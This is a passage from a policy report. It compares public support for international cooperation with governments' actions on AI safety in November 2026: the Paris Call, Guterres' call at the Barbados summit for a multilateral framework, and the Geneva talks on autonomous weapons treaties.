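In the United States, national averages also matter less than the views of each party's voters, because a treaty needs votes from both parties unless one holds at least two-thirds of the Senate. Republicans leaned more towards national control than other Americans in Fathom's survey, so Republican senators are the most likely to block a treaty. But in the Rockefeller poll, 50% of Republicans supported international cooperation in general, even if it required some national sacrifice, while 28% opposed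 it and the rest were neutral. Among Democrats, 77% supported it.

A treaty that plausibly restrained China might therefore win some Republican support, especially if a Republican president negotiated it. But the American and Chinese publics distrust each other, which would make the details hard to agree on. American senators would probably demand strong proof that China was complying, and China would probably demand the same access in return. Allowing inspectors into American data centres could then reduce support for the treaty in the Senate, much like the extra inspections in the two-country example.

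In China, the leadership decides whether to join an agreement, and public opinion is unlikely to block its decision. That decision depends mainly on whether the leadership expects to gain from limits on AI and whether it trusts the United States to keep to them, neither of which can be measured by surveying ordinary people.

### What governments did in November 2026

Public opinion can be compared with what governments were willing to do in three diplomatic efforts in November 2026. On 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating the most advanced AI models and to share information about serious incidents. Developers promised to build shutdown mechanisms into their models.

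The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories and states that the declaration remains open to others. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed.

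Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The declaration sets no common limits on risk. It also leaves much of the work at the national level, since it commits its signatories to safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise.

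Governments' decisions to sign the declaration do not appear to track public support for cooperation. The Rockefeller poll covered five of the nine signatories. Support for cooperation at some national cost was 55% in Norway, 52% in Canada and the United Kingdom, 49% in France and 34% in Japan, the lowest of the 34 countries polled. It was higher in the United States (61%) and China (68%), which did not sign. The comparison is rough because the poll was not about AI and some governments may never have been invited to sign. The declaration was also voluntary, so governments could sign it without much public support.

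At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods for verifying risks (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

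Of the three efforts, this proposal comes closest to the agreements that people preferred in the experiment by Gallego and colleagues, with UN leadership, many members and some enforcement. The 58% who trust the UN may also help Guterres make his case. But he can only propose a framework, which governments would have to write and fund. The American government took a different approach in September, when Trump brought together leading executives who signed an agreement mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

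Participants at the Barbados summit also asked for investment in AI in poorer countries, including computer chips that countries in a region could share. Governments there could point to these benefits when talking to voters. In the Rockefeller poll, support for cooperation was 18 points higher among people who expected it to help those in poverty than among people who did not. Taxpayers in richer countries might still ask what they would get in return.

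The third effort concerned autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on these weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly harmful weapons, then met in Geneva from 16 November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, while the chair of the relevant committee had proposed taking two. Halfway through the meeting, 98 states supported binding rules, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

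Supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons did not get a mandate to negotiate one. The convention works by consensus, so all 128 parties had to agree. On 21 November, after an all-night session, the conference asked countries "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the weaker result to Russia. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes it to both Russia and the United States. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports more broadly that countries with the technology were reluctant to accept binding rules.

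The Geneva talks resemble the two-country example, but with 128 governments. Under a consensus rule, the least willing government sets the limit, however much support grows elsewhere. Public opinion in the countries that objected is also unlikely to have helped much. Americans had no significant preference between national and international rules on military AI. Neither of the two large AI experiments covered Russia, where the public has little power to change military policy.

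Countries that want binding rules could negotiate outside the convention, where no single government could block them. Supporters of a landmine ban did this and concluded a treaty in 1997 without the United States, Russia or China. The same approach could produce a binding treaty on autonomous weapons that many countries join, but it might not cover the countries developing the most advanced weapons.
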